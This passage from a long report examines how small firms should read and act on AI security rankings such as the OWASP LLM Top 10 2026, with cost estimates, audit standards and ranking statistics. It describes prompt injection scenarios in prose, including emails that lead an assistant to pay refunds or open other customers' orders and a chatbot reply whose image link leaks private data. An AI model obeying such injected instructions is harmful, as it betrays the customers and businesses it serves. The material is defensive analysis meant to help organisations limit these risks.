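| Breier and colleagues | The freelancer, with the manager | Prompt injection |
| Australian Signals Directorate | The operations manager | What the assistant can do by itself |
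| Cyber Readiness Institute | The assistant's supplier | The recommender |

Surprisingly, the manager could tick all nine statements in the Australian checklist, which cover data, suppliers, staff training and incidents, while the assistant went on paying refunds to strangers. The body of the guidance recommends involving a person in high-stakes decisions, but the checklist omits this. The Cyber Readiness Institute's list fills this gap with a question about whether the customer can require human approval for specific actions.

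The institute also tells firms to look for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor confirms that a supplier has operated its security controls over a period. This is reasonable, but the report is better evidence of how the supplier guards its computers than of whether the assistant will follow instructions in a stranger's email. None of these questionnaires estimates losses or compares the cost of fixes, so the shop would still have had to do both itself.

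### What the official advice would change

The strictest official advice on agents comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. In one scenario similar to the shop's, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, and an attacker compromises an add-on and from there reaches billing and refunds.

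Taken literally, this would rule out the shop's assistant, since customers' emails contain names, addresses and complaints. But the agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. The Cyber Readiness Institute, writing for small firms, accepts more ambitious uses but asks that a person approve high-risk actions, including sending emails to customers.

The shop can test that last recommendation with the same arithmetic. If the assistant sends 20,000 emails a year and each takes 30 seconds to approve, the checks cost about £2,500. With lookups restricted, the expected loss from disclosure is between £100 and £1,500. Approving every email therefore costs more than it saves on average, although a shop that could not survive a disclosure might still check the few emails that contain personal details.

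Ordinary security may matter more than any of this. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI powered cyber threats* (2026) that most successful cyber attacks exploit basic failures. It expects organisations that hold personal data to have the five technical controls of the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which include prompt software updates and limits on who can access what. A criminal with a stolen staff password could download the shop's customer list without emailing the assistant. Firms that have not started can use the NCSC's free Cyber Action Toolkit, launched in October 2025, which techUK's *New NCSC toolkit helps small businesses take first steps* (2025) describes as suitable for sole traders and small organisations.

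### When to pay for an hour of expert help

An hour with a specialist might cost the shop £150. It is worth paying for if the specialist's answer could change a decision and nobody at the shop can find that answer themselves.

The chance of a disclosure fails this test. A specialist might estimate 2 per cent instead of the manager's 3, but would have little more evidence, and the shop should restrict lookups either way. Extraction also fails, because the advice would cost three times the highest estimate of the loss.

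The better use of the hour is to check whether the two fixes work. The specialist can send a test copy of the assistant a few dozen emails with hidden instructions and see whether any of them makes it open another customer's order or issue a refund without approval. The shop should book another hour before it raises the £200 limit or connects the assistant to anything new, such as the accounts software, or as soon as a refund appears that nobody can explain.

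Choosing the specialist is harder. The shop's IT provider is the obvious person to ask, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) points small businesses to a list of questions for such providers. But David C has found that many security professionals wrongly assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers know how to prevent SQL injection completely, but nobody knows how to do that for prompt injection. The manager can therefore begin by asking, "How would you stop a customer's email from giving our assistant orders?" A good specialist will start by asking what the assistant is allowed to do, while anyone who promises a product that will stop the attack is the wrong person to hire.

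## How the guidance is communicated

Unlike the operations manager at the kitchenware shop, who spent an afternoon making a ranking, most managers will read one that somebody else made. It will help them only if they understand the order correctly and can tell what to do in response.

### A 122-page document

The names of the ten risks in OWASP's 2026 ranking for language models take a minute to read, but the document explaining them takes about four hours at two minutes a page. The security testing company Citadelo reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the document is 122 pages long, up from 46 in the previous edition.

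OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide for developers, architects, security teams and heads of information security. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, but downloads don't show who read it or how much they read. Invicti considers the new appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, the most immediately useful structural change for people who run compliance programmes. The letting agency has no such programme, so the appendix is no use to it.

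Small organisations could get more help from the way OWASP arranges its fixes for sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the fixes come in tiers, so that a team can start with some and add others later. The tiers order the fixes rather than the dangers, so the first tier does not necessarily address the worst danger.

With some translation, the letting agency's manager could act on six of the ten entries without technical staff.

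| Place | Entry | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Write down the worst thing a stranger's message could make the chatbot do |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Disconnect any folder that tenants should not see |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Switch off any action the chatbot does not need |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Set a monthly spending limit |
| 7 | Misinformation | Have a person check answers about deposits and notice periods |
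| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Take door codes and private phone numbers out of the chatbot's instructions |

The other four entries mostly give the manager questions to ask the supplier. The eighth may be the most urgent of the six. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover a model's hidden instructions, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of them. If somebody at the agency has put the key-safe code in those instructions so the chatbot can help plumbers, the manager should remove it today, wherever the entry ranks on the list.

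A manager who doesn't know where to start could ask three questions that Mend recommends for every AI component. Can it use other tools or systems? Does it remember anything between sessions? What can it change, and what depends on that?

The codes in OWASP's list can also confuse people because their meanings can change between editions. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition but is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A supplier who says it has "dealt with LLM06" could mean either, so the manager should ask for the name of the risk and the year of the list.

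### One entry rewritten as an instruction

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives an example that would suit many offices. An assistant only needs to summarise incoming email, but the add-on connecting it to the mailbox can also send messages, so a malicious email could make the assistant forward private information.

OWASP lists three ways to prevent this. The developer can choose an add-on that only reads email, connect it through "an OAuth session with a read-only scope", or make the user press "send" on every draft. (OAuth lets one program use another with limited permissions and without the user's password.) This is good advice, and Citadelo reports that OWASP's recommendations for excessive agency changed little in 2026. But an office manager would not know which of the three to choose, who should do it or how to tell whether it had worked. The same advice could look like this:

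| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Owner | The office manager, or the deputy if the manager is away |
| Action | By Friday, open the mailbox's list of connected apps and remove the assistant's permission to send or delete email. If you cannot remove it, disconnect the assistant. |
| Check | On the first working day of each month, open the list again. The assistant should have permission to read email and nothing else. |
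| If the check fails | Disconnect the assistant and phone the supplier |

The check uses the list of permissions because the assistant's answers are unreliable. If the manager asks whether the assistant can send email, it may answer incorrectly. It may also refuse to send a test message even though it has permission to send email, and a cleverer message could get it to send one.

The shortened instruction leaves out the option of approving each draft, which an office that needs the assistant to reply to customers would want. It also omits OWASP's suggestions to log the assistant's activity and limit how fast it can act, which reduce the damage without preventing it. Deciding what to drop takes technical knowledge that the reader lacks. A supplier is in the best position to decide, because it has that knowledge and also knows what its menus look like.

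### Too much reasonable advice

Ordinary computer security has had this problem for longer, and researchers have measured it. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues collected 1,264 documents about online security for *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020). Some were top Google results for searches suggested by 50 members of the public, and others came from sites that security specialists, IT staff and librarians recommended. About half contained advice for ordinary users. The researchers reduced this advice to 374 separate instructions, such as "use a password manager".

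The study recruited 1,586 people who roughly matched the US population and 41 security professionals. For each instruction, three members of the public rated how hard it would be to follow, and three professionals judged whether it would work.

The professionals considered 89 per cent of the advice effective, and the public gave only 49 of the 374 instructions the worst rating on any of four measures of difficulty. But neither group settled on a few priorities. The professionals placed 118 instructions among the top five things they would recommend, and the public placed 146 among the top three things they should try to do. The two groups' priorities had little or no correlation.

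The figure of 118 may exaggerate the disagreement. The professionals worked in batches of ten and rated 38 instructions each on average, so they did not compare all 374 side by side. Someone who saw the whole list might have been stricter.

Some of the professionals' individual judgements were also odd. All those who rated the advice to change passwords only after a compromise called it harmful, although NIST's latest guidance supported it. The professionals estimated that "use encryption" would reduce a person's risk by 50 per cent, but "encrypt your hard drive" by only 5 per cent. They thought that putting devices on separate networks would reduce risk by 40 per cent, but the public rated this worst on all four measures of difficulty. An expert ranking that ignores difficulty would put separating devices well above easier steps that people might actually take.

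People were more likely to say they followed an instruction if it seemed easy and important. This is a correlation between people's answers, so making an instruction easier might not change what anyone does. In *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, Redmiles argues that the lack of priorities is hardest on users with the fewest resources, who have to choose from hundreds of instructions by themselves.

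The 2020 study also tested comprehension by having people fill in words missing from a text. Texts from security companies scored well, while the help pages of Google, Apple and Facebook averaged under 50 per cent. Yet people gave all the texts similar ratings for ease of reading. A manager may therefore sincerely call a ranking clear without having understood it. A better test is to ask what the manager will do because of it.

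Readability formulas are no substitute for that test. In *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice*, Redmiles, Morales and colleagues (2018) scored 1,878 documents with the Flesch formula:

Score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier reading. Fewer than a quarter of the documents reached the "standard" level, roughly that of *Reader's Digest*. But a high score doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the advice. "Wash the dishes" and "Cap the tokens" both score 91, which counts as very easy, yet the second doesn't help a manager who doesn't know that a token is a word or part of a word and that suppliers often charge by the token.

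### Short lists for ordinary security

Redmiles and colleagues conclude that experts should measure which habits protect people and recommend the smallest useful set. Three established schemes for organisations are designed to keep their lists of recommendations short.

| Scheme | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware |
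| Essential Eight (Australia) | Eight measures, including backups, multi-factor login and limits on administrator accounts, each with levels of maturity |
| CIS Controls, first implementation group (US) | 56 safeguards, out of 153, for organisations with little security expertise |

These schemes list things to do, whereas OWASP's Top 10 lists things that can go wrong. Under Cyber Essentials, for example, a firm has to install critical updates within 14 days of release, and the owner can check whether that happened. The firm has to meet all five controls, so nobody needs to decide whether firewalls matter more than updates. The order of a list matters much less when the list is short enough to finish. Finishing is harder with the 56 CIS safeguards, which would take more than a year at one a week.

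There is some evidence that such lists work. The UK government has publicised a finding that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. But the firms that adopt the controls are probably more careful in other ways too. Suppose the controls had no effect, and that each year careful firms made 1 claim per 100 firms and careless firms made 5. If all the firms with the controls were careful, and the rest were half careful and half careless, the firms with the controls would still make 67 per cent fewer claims (1 per 100 firms, compared with 3). Insurance claims also leave out any loss that a firm did not notice or did not insure.

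Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University (2015) avoided this problem by studying weaknesses instead of firms. They examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the Cyber Essentials controls would wholly or partly deal with nearly all of them. However, this judgement assumes that firms apply the controls properly, and real firms forget updates. A stronger test would offer free help with the controls to a random half of a group of small firms, then compare incidents in the two halves.

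All three schemes began before offices had AI assistants that read their email, so a firm could follow any of them and still let a chatbot pay refunds to strangers. But their principles still apply. Mend points out that most of the measures that limit the damage from a fooled model are familiar to software security teams, such as minimal access, spending limits and human approval for anything irreversible. A letting agency that already limits which files a temporary employee can open could apply the same limits to its chatbot.

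### How people misread a rank

A rank gives the order of the risks but not the distance between them, which can mislead readers. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Users (Computed with Matrix Factorization)*, from the study of 374 instructions, includes the score behind each place, with the lowest score first. The first two instructions, to buy devices with a security-focused platform and never to tell anyone your passwords, both score 0.748, and the next two both score 0.84. Without the scores, a reader would assume that the first instruction mattered more than the second. OWASP's announcement gives no scores for its ten risks, so its readers cannot tell how far prompt injection is ahead of disclosure.

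People can also mistake a high rank for a high frequency. The software company Superblocks, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises readers to test for the top two risks first because they remain "the highest-incidence risks by a wide margin". Testing for them is sensible, but the reason is wrong for prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten if the risks had been ranked by incidents alone. A manager who believed this claim might take a year without incidents as proof that the chatbot was safe.

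OWASP lists only the ten risks it considers most critical, so the tenth is not necessarily safe to ignore. In 2026 the tenth risk is improper output handling, in which other software acts on a model's output without checking it. For example, a chatbot's reply might contain a link to a picture, which the reader's browser fetches automatically. If an attacker has got the chatbot to put private data in the link's address, the browser sends the data to the attacker's computer when it requests the picture. An attack that starts by exploiting the first risk on the list can therefore cause harm through the tenth.

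Output handling was fifth in 2025, but its fall doesn't mean that it has become less dangerous. Invicti reports that the entry now covers more, including these automatic fetches. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, said it fell because "everything above it got more urgent". (The article attaches the warning to a different entry, embedding weaknesses, but the quotation is about output handling.)

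The published order only partly supports this explanation. Excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation climbed the list, which alone would have pushed output handling down to eighth. It finished tenth because hidden context exposure and embedding weaknesses also overtook it, although embedding weaknesses itself fell from eighth to ninth. OWASP had widened the scope of hidden context exposure, but according to Invicti the scope of embedding weaknesses did not change. Either embedding weaknesses also became more urgent or the combined evidence put output handling lower than before, but the ranks alone can't show which.

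Copying the list adds further mistakes. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has only the first three risks in the right places. It puts output handling sixth and unbounded consumption tenth, although the article's text says that output handling dropped to tenth. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, then summarised the article and included a table of the ten risks. A manager should check a risk's rank in OWASP's own document before spending money because of it.

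### The same threats in different formats

Some of these misreadings depend on the format. The examples below show the kitchenware shop's four threats in different formats, based on the middle of the manager's estimates. Red means an expected yearly loss above £1,000, and green means one below £100.

| Threat | Rank | Score | Colour | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | 1 | £3,000 | Red | Deal with first |
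| Injected refunds | 2 | £1,400 | Red | Deal with first |
| Fake clicks | 3 | £750 | Amber | Deal with first |
| Model extraction | 4 | £28 | Green | Leave for now |

The ranks hide how much the threats differ in size. The expected loss from refunds is about twice that from fake clicks, which is about 27 times that from extraction, yet both gaps appear as one rank. The scores show this difference, but the £1,400 for refunds looks more exact than it is, since the manager's range was £400 to £2,400. The colours are quick to read but depend on the chosen thresholds. If red started at £1,500, refunds would turn amber with no change in risk. About one man in twelve has trouble telling some colours apart, so a chart also needs words.

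Readers can also misunderstand ratings given in words. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which assigns fixed numerical meanings to phrases such as "very likely". People read the phrases as much less extreme than the panel intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the misunderstanding. The shop could likewise write "likely (2 to 12 times a year)" instead of "likely".

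Tiers suit the shop best because its first three estimates overlap. A sensible summary for the owner would give the tier, the range and the fix, but not the rank. That would also keep the owner from putting off the cheaper refund check to deal with disclosure first.

### Scenarios written by language models

A short story about an attack can explain what a rank or colour leaves out. If the manager describes an email that gets the assistant to refund £200 before anyone at the shop reads it, a colleague in customer service can say whether that could happen. Language models can write such stories quickly, and FRAME uses one to do so.

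A model may fill gaps with plausible but invented details. For example, it might write this for the letting agency: "A stranger posing as a landlord messages the chatbot, which opens the deposits file and sends 240 tenants' bank details to an outside address. The agency loses £40,000." If the chatbot cannot open the deposits file, this attack is impossible. If the agency never gave the model any figures, the 240 tenants and the £40,000 are also invented, and someone could easily use them in a budget.

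Details can also make an event seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. A detailed story about a fake landlord may likewise seem more likely than the broader threat that includes it, "somebody gets data out of the chatbot". A model can also write an equally vivid scenario for the fifth attack on a list as for the first, so readers can't infer the ranking from how vivid the scenarios are.

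The agency can reduce these problems by giving the model a list of what the chatbot can read and do, copied from its settings, and telling the model to use only that list and leave out figures. Somebody should then check each step of the story against the settings. If nobody at the agency knows whether the chatbot can open the deposits file, the manager should ask the supplier before considering the rest of the story.

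## Auditing rankings and keeping them current

A ranking can be badly made, and an organisation can fail to act on a good one, so each needs its own audit. An audit of the ranking checks how its publisher arrived at the order. An audit of the organisation checks whether it knows which AI systems it runs, has chosen protections for them and has tested those protections. The kitchenware shop could pass its own audit even if nobody could check the order of the list it started from.

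### Can anyone rebuild the order?

Somebody outside the project should be able to rebuild a ranking from published information. The table shows how much of OWASP's 2026 list for language models an outsider could rebuild from OWASP's announcements and security press coverage.

| Question | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|
| Who voted? | Hundreds of practitioners, with no breakdown by employer or field |
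| Which incidents? | 7,714 records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms |
| Which weights? | Three quarters for the vote and one quarter for incidents |
| How accurate were the classifiers that sorted the records? | No figure |
| Can somebody else reproduce the order? | No, because the formula and both sets of scores are missing |
| Who pays? | The OWASP Foundation and named sponsors |

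The classifier's accuracy is not reported, and its errors could change the order of the ranking. Suppose the 6,639 classified records include 400 real prompt injections and 350 cases of another risk. The classifier correctly labels 60 per cent of the injections and 90 per cent of the other cases, and wrongly adds to each group 1 per cent of the records that don't belong in it. It will count 302 injections and 378 cases of the other risk, so the rarer risk will rank higher.

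An overall accuracy figure would not expose this. Injections make up only 6 per cent of the records in the example, so a classifier that missed every one could still be 94 per cent accurate. OWASP would need to publish the accuracy for each risk, measured on records that people had sorted by hand.

An auditor would also try other weights. If one risk leads another by *a* points in the vote and trails it by *b* points on incidents, the two change places when the weight on incidents passes *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). With a lead of 30 points and a deficit of 80, this tipping point is 30 ÷ 110, or 27 per cent, so a small increase from the 25 per cent that OWASP used would reverse the order. If a risk leads on both, no weights can reverse the order. The list has nine pairs of neighbouring risks, so OWASP could publish every tipping point between neighbours in nine lines.

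The vote needs a similar check, because other practitioners might have voted differently. The auditor could use a method called the bootstrap, which involves drawing a new set of voters at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ranking. The auditor would do this a thousand times. If disclosure finished above excessive agency in only 550 of the thousand rankings, the vote would be weak evidence for ranking it higher.

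The letting agency cannot do any of this, but it can at least check whether a list comes with weights, scores and error rates before using the list to decide how to spend its money.

### Vendors as sponsors

Security companies help pay for OWASP's list. The sponsorship programme began in November 2024, when OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition. The announcement of the 2026 edition named four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, all of which sell security products. According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logo in every project document, and some of the money supports data gathering. Sponsors may therefore help fund the incident evidence that OWASP uses to check the practitioners' vote.

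The concern is that a high rank creates demand for products that address the risk. Michael Bargury's company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents and supports the project. In OWASP's announcement, Bargury said that excessive agency's third place "tells enterprises where to start". He may well be right, since the vote and the incidents agreed about it, but nobody outside the project can tell how many voters had something to sell.

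OWASP's main safeguard is open participation. Its *Project Governance* allows anyone to join, propose changes and debate them, and requires the project to document major decisions publicly. Most proposals pass without a vote if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. OWASP also says that sponsorship has no effect on governance.

This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because when the project votes on how it is run, only the board, the core team and the leads of individual initiatives have binding votes. The board appoints the core team, and the two together elect the board. Taking part also takes time, and a letting agency can't pay staff to do it as a security company can.

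The OWASP Foundation, the project's parent body, requires its board members to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of the related discussion and vote, according to OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026). OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025) also bars them from steering strategy in favour of any particular entity. The AI project's governance document has no such rule for the people who choose the weights or vote on the risks.

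The best test of vendor influence would be to recalculate the ranking without the votes of people who work for security vendors. OWASP would have to ask voters where they work, but it could keep their names private. If the order stayed the same, vendor influence would be much less of a concern. One reason to expect little distortion is that the project's main advice, to limit what a fooled model can do, often requires no new product. Press coverage is not much of a check, because SC Media produced its article on the list in partnership with the project.

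### What counts as evidence at the kitchenware shop

An auditor visiting the shop would care more about what the manager did after the ranking than about the ranking itself, and would want evidence beyond the manager's word.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knows which AI systems it runs | A list written from memory | A dated list that matches the shop's invoices and the apps connected to its accounts |
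| A person approves every refund | A written policy | Refund records with an approver's name on each |
| The assistant opens only the sender's own order | The supplier's brochure | Results of test emails that asked for somebody else's order |
| The shop reviews its risks after a change | A calendar reminder | Dated notes of the last review and what the manager decided |

Auditors often check a sample of records. If an auditor picks 25 refunds at random and all of them have an approver, refunds without approval are probably rare. If 10 per cent of all refunds lacked approval, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only 7 per cent (0.9²⁵). If 5 per cent lacked approval, the chance would be 28 per cent, so the sample could easily miss the problem. Sampling is unnecessary if the refund software can list every refund without an approver.

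Someone other than the freelancer should test the restricted lookups, because the freelancer built them and will tend to try the cases they were designed to handle.

### Who has to do what

Six documents come up often in discussions of AI security audits. Only one is law, and its strictest rules don't apply to most small deployers.

| Document | Status | Who carries the security duty | Typical evidence |
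|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | Voluntary, published January 2025 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Inventory, risk assessment, test results, logs |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard, adopted December 2025 | Different groups for different principles | The same, checked with a separate conformance guide |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard, published December 2023 | Any organisation that adopts it | Risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews |
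| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary US guidance, preliminary draft published December 2025 | Any organisation that adopts it | A comparison of current and intended practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, for high-risk systems only | The provider of the system | Technical documentation and test results |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Shared between suppliers and the customer | A completed questionnaire or an outside assessment |

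A UK business that rents a chatbot should start with the UK Code. National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* explains that developers create or adapt models and system operators are businesses that put them to use. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025) equates system operators with "deployers", the EU's term. The letting agency is therefore a system operator. The small software firm is both a developer and a system operator if it adapts a model and runs the result itself.

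Under the Code, system operators keep an inventory of their AI assets, assess the threats, give a system only the permissions it needs, test it before deployment and log what it does. The agency could manage the inventory and the permissions, but it would need the supplier's help with testing, which the Code expects developers to provide. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80 per cent of respondents to the government's consultation on the Code supported its plan, but respondents also warned that the market might not have enough people with the skills to carry it out.

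The UK Code became the basis for a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The earlier version, which ETSI (2025) published as a technical specification, divides 13 principles into 72 smaller ones that an organisation can track. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is the full European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Businesses can choose whether to follow the European Standard.

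ETSI's standard is much easier to audit than a list of threats because it names the groups primarily responsible for each principle and marks requirements with "shall". An auditor can decide whether an organisation has met a requirement, and a companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, describes how.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes. An accredited auditor can certify the organisation after reading its documents and checking that staff follow them. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but it does not show that a chatbot can withstand a malicious email. It also has a stated scope, so a customer should check that the scope includes the service it rents. The letting agency would gain little from getting certified itself.

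The agency would gain more from the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. The matrix has 243 control objectives, far too many for an office manager, but it separates the duties of model suppliers, application suppliers and customers, and it includes a questionnaire for suppliers. The agency can ask its supplier for the completed questionnaire and read the answers about customer data, permissions and testing.

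The NIST Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cyber security framework to AI. Only part of it covers protecting AI systems, and the rest covers using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the six that names attacks in law. It requires high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. This duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sold it under its own name. A deployer has other duties under Article 26, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. A deployer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changing it.

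The shop's assistant and recommender are not high-risk under the Act, but software that sorts job applications generally is. A UK firm can fall under the Act if it sells such a system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so a firm should check the current text for the date.

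For most small UK deployers, data protection law matters more than any of these. An organisation that handles personal data must protect it with appropriate measures and regularly test whether they work, whether or not it uses AI. The results of the shop's test emails would therefore also be useful evidence that it is meeting its legal duties.

### Why a top ten is not an audit standard

A supplier's claim that its chatbot is "OWASP Top 10 compliant" means little, because the list has no pass mark. For example, no defence stops every prompt injection, so an auditor could never mark it as prevented. A usable requirement would be narrower, such as "the refund software rejects any refund that a person has not approved".

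The list also does not specify who should act. If a supplier and its customer both read "excessive agency", each may expect the other to remove the chatbot's unnecessary permissions. And an organisation cannot comply with a ranking, because whether disclosure is ranked second or fourth does not affect whether the letting agency has disconnected its deposits folder.

OWASP described its 2021 Top 10 for web applications as mainly an awareness document, and recommended a separate verification standard to anyone who wanted testable requirements. A top ten can still help an auditor check coverage. If the shop's risk assessment omits unbounded consumption, for instance, the auditor can ask whether anybody has considered what a flood of requests would cost. When a supplier says it complies with a top ten, the customer should ask what the supplier tested, when, and what failed.

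### How far OWASP's list has moved

The list for language models has had three main editions, from August 2023, November 2024 (dated 2025) and August 2026. Several entries changed names between editions. The table treats unbounded consumption as the successor to denial of service, misinformation as the successor to overreliance, and hidden context exposure as the successor to system prompt leakage.

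| Risk, by its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
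| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6 × *D* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of entries and *D* is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, *D* is 58, so the correlation is 1 − 348 ÷ 990, or 0.65.

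Most of the movement came from output handling, which fell five places, and unbounded consumption, which rose four. Together they contribute 41 of the 58 in the sum of squared rank changes. Of the 45 pairs of risks, 33 kept the same order. Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest climb on the list, but it rose three places, one fewer than unbounded consumption.

The 2026 edition changed less than its predecessor did, even though it used a new method. For the eight risks that appear in all three editions, ranked only against one another, the correlation was 0.43 between the first two editions and 0.71 between the last two. OWASP ranked both earlier editions by vote, and they were about 15 months apart, compared with 21 months for the last two. Eight risks are too few for a precise comparison, but practitioners' opinions can evidently reorder the list without incident data.

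A single change in rank can mislead. Unbounded consumption fell from fourth to tenth and then rose to sixth. A firm that dropped its spending limits in 2025 because the risk was at the bottom of the list would have been without them when it moved back up.

### The world, the method or the definition?

A risk can move up a published ranking because attacks have become more common or more harmful, because the publisher has changed how it counts, or because the entry has been widened to cover more. Only the first gives an organisation a reason to change its own estimates.

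The rise of excessive agency is the ranking change most likely to reflect a real change. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a security software company, told ReversingLabs that most early applications were simple chat windows or single-step tools, whereas agents with memory and access to files had become normal by 2026. The incident data cannot explain the rise, because the vote also put excessive agency near the top. Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place, as they would if excessive agency had moved above them and nothing else had changed.

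Misinformation's change in rank is more likely due to the new method, because a ranking by vote alone would probably have left it near the bottom. Wrong answers may have become more damaging now that software acts on them, but the change in rank is poor evidence of that.

For unbounded consumption, it is hard to separate a change in the threat from a change in its definition. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, an AI security company, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, which makes an attack more expensive for the victim. But OWASP also redefined the entry, moving its emphasis from stopping a service to running up costs, so voters who had considered the old entry a minor nuisance may have been judging something different in 2026.

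Many entries on the list now have wider definitions. Prompt injection includes instructions hidden in images and audio, poisoning includes tampering during later training, and hidden context exposure covers far more than the system prompt, which the old entry was named after. A wider entry should receive more votes and incidents even if attackers do nothing new. Output handling is the exception, because it fell in the ranking despite its wider definition.

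OWASP could separate these causes with fairly little effort. Publishing the 2026 order by vote alone would show how much the incident data had changed each entry's rank. To measure the effect of the definitions, the project could show half of the voters the old descriptions and the other half the new ones. Any difference between the halves' votes, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the wording.

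### Editions, releases, revisions and scans

Publishers have to choose between a list that stays still long enough for people to use and one that keeps up with attackers.

| Way of updating | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated editions | OWASP's Top 10 | Supplier and customer can refer to the same list | The list can be nearly two years old |
| Frequent releases | MITRE's ATLAS catalogue | New techniques appear quickly | References and counts soon go out of date |
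| Revised taxonomies | NIST's catalogue of attacks | Terms stay stable and experts review changes | Revisions are slow |
| Automatic literature scans | FRAME's data set | New papers can enter at little cost | Errors and research fashions enter too |

Vassilev and colleagues released the first public draft of NIST's catalogue in March 2023, and the current, carefully revised edition came two years later. Although that is quick for a standards body, it is slow for anyone worried about AI agents.

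Documents that build on one another add further delay. When ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, it still listed the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue in its references, although the new edition had been out for nine months. These references are only background reading, so the delay does not affect what the standard requires, but a reader who followed them would find an old description of the attacks.

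OWASP maps its ten risks to specific versions of nine frameworks in an appendix, so the mapping stays correct for those versions. But techniques that MITRE adds to ATLAS in its monthly releases will be missing until OWASP updates the appendix.

Repeating FRAME's literature search every month could update the ranking even faster. But the ranking would shift whenever a topic became fashionable among researchers, and a person would have to check each new record before it changed a score.

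A dated edition is the most practical choice for a small organisation. The manager can write "OWASP 2026" beside a decision, and a successor will know which list was used. The monthly catalogues are more useful to suppliers and consultants, who can check them and tell their customers about anything important.

### The list for other kinds of machine learning

OWASP has a separate project, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, for systems such as fraud filters and image classifiers. The list appears to be dormant, although OWASP's page still describes it as a draft that changes frequently. A copy of the project's wiki has an edit date of 24 August 2023. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, still labels the entries with that year, such as "ML02:2023 Data Poisoning Attack".

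This leaves a gap for organisations whose main risks do not involve a language model. The draft includes altered inputs, model theft and membership inference, which are the main threats to the refund-photograph model, the used-car valuation site and the hospital with its rare-disease data. A firm that applied the language-model list to a fraud filter could miss evasion.

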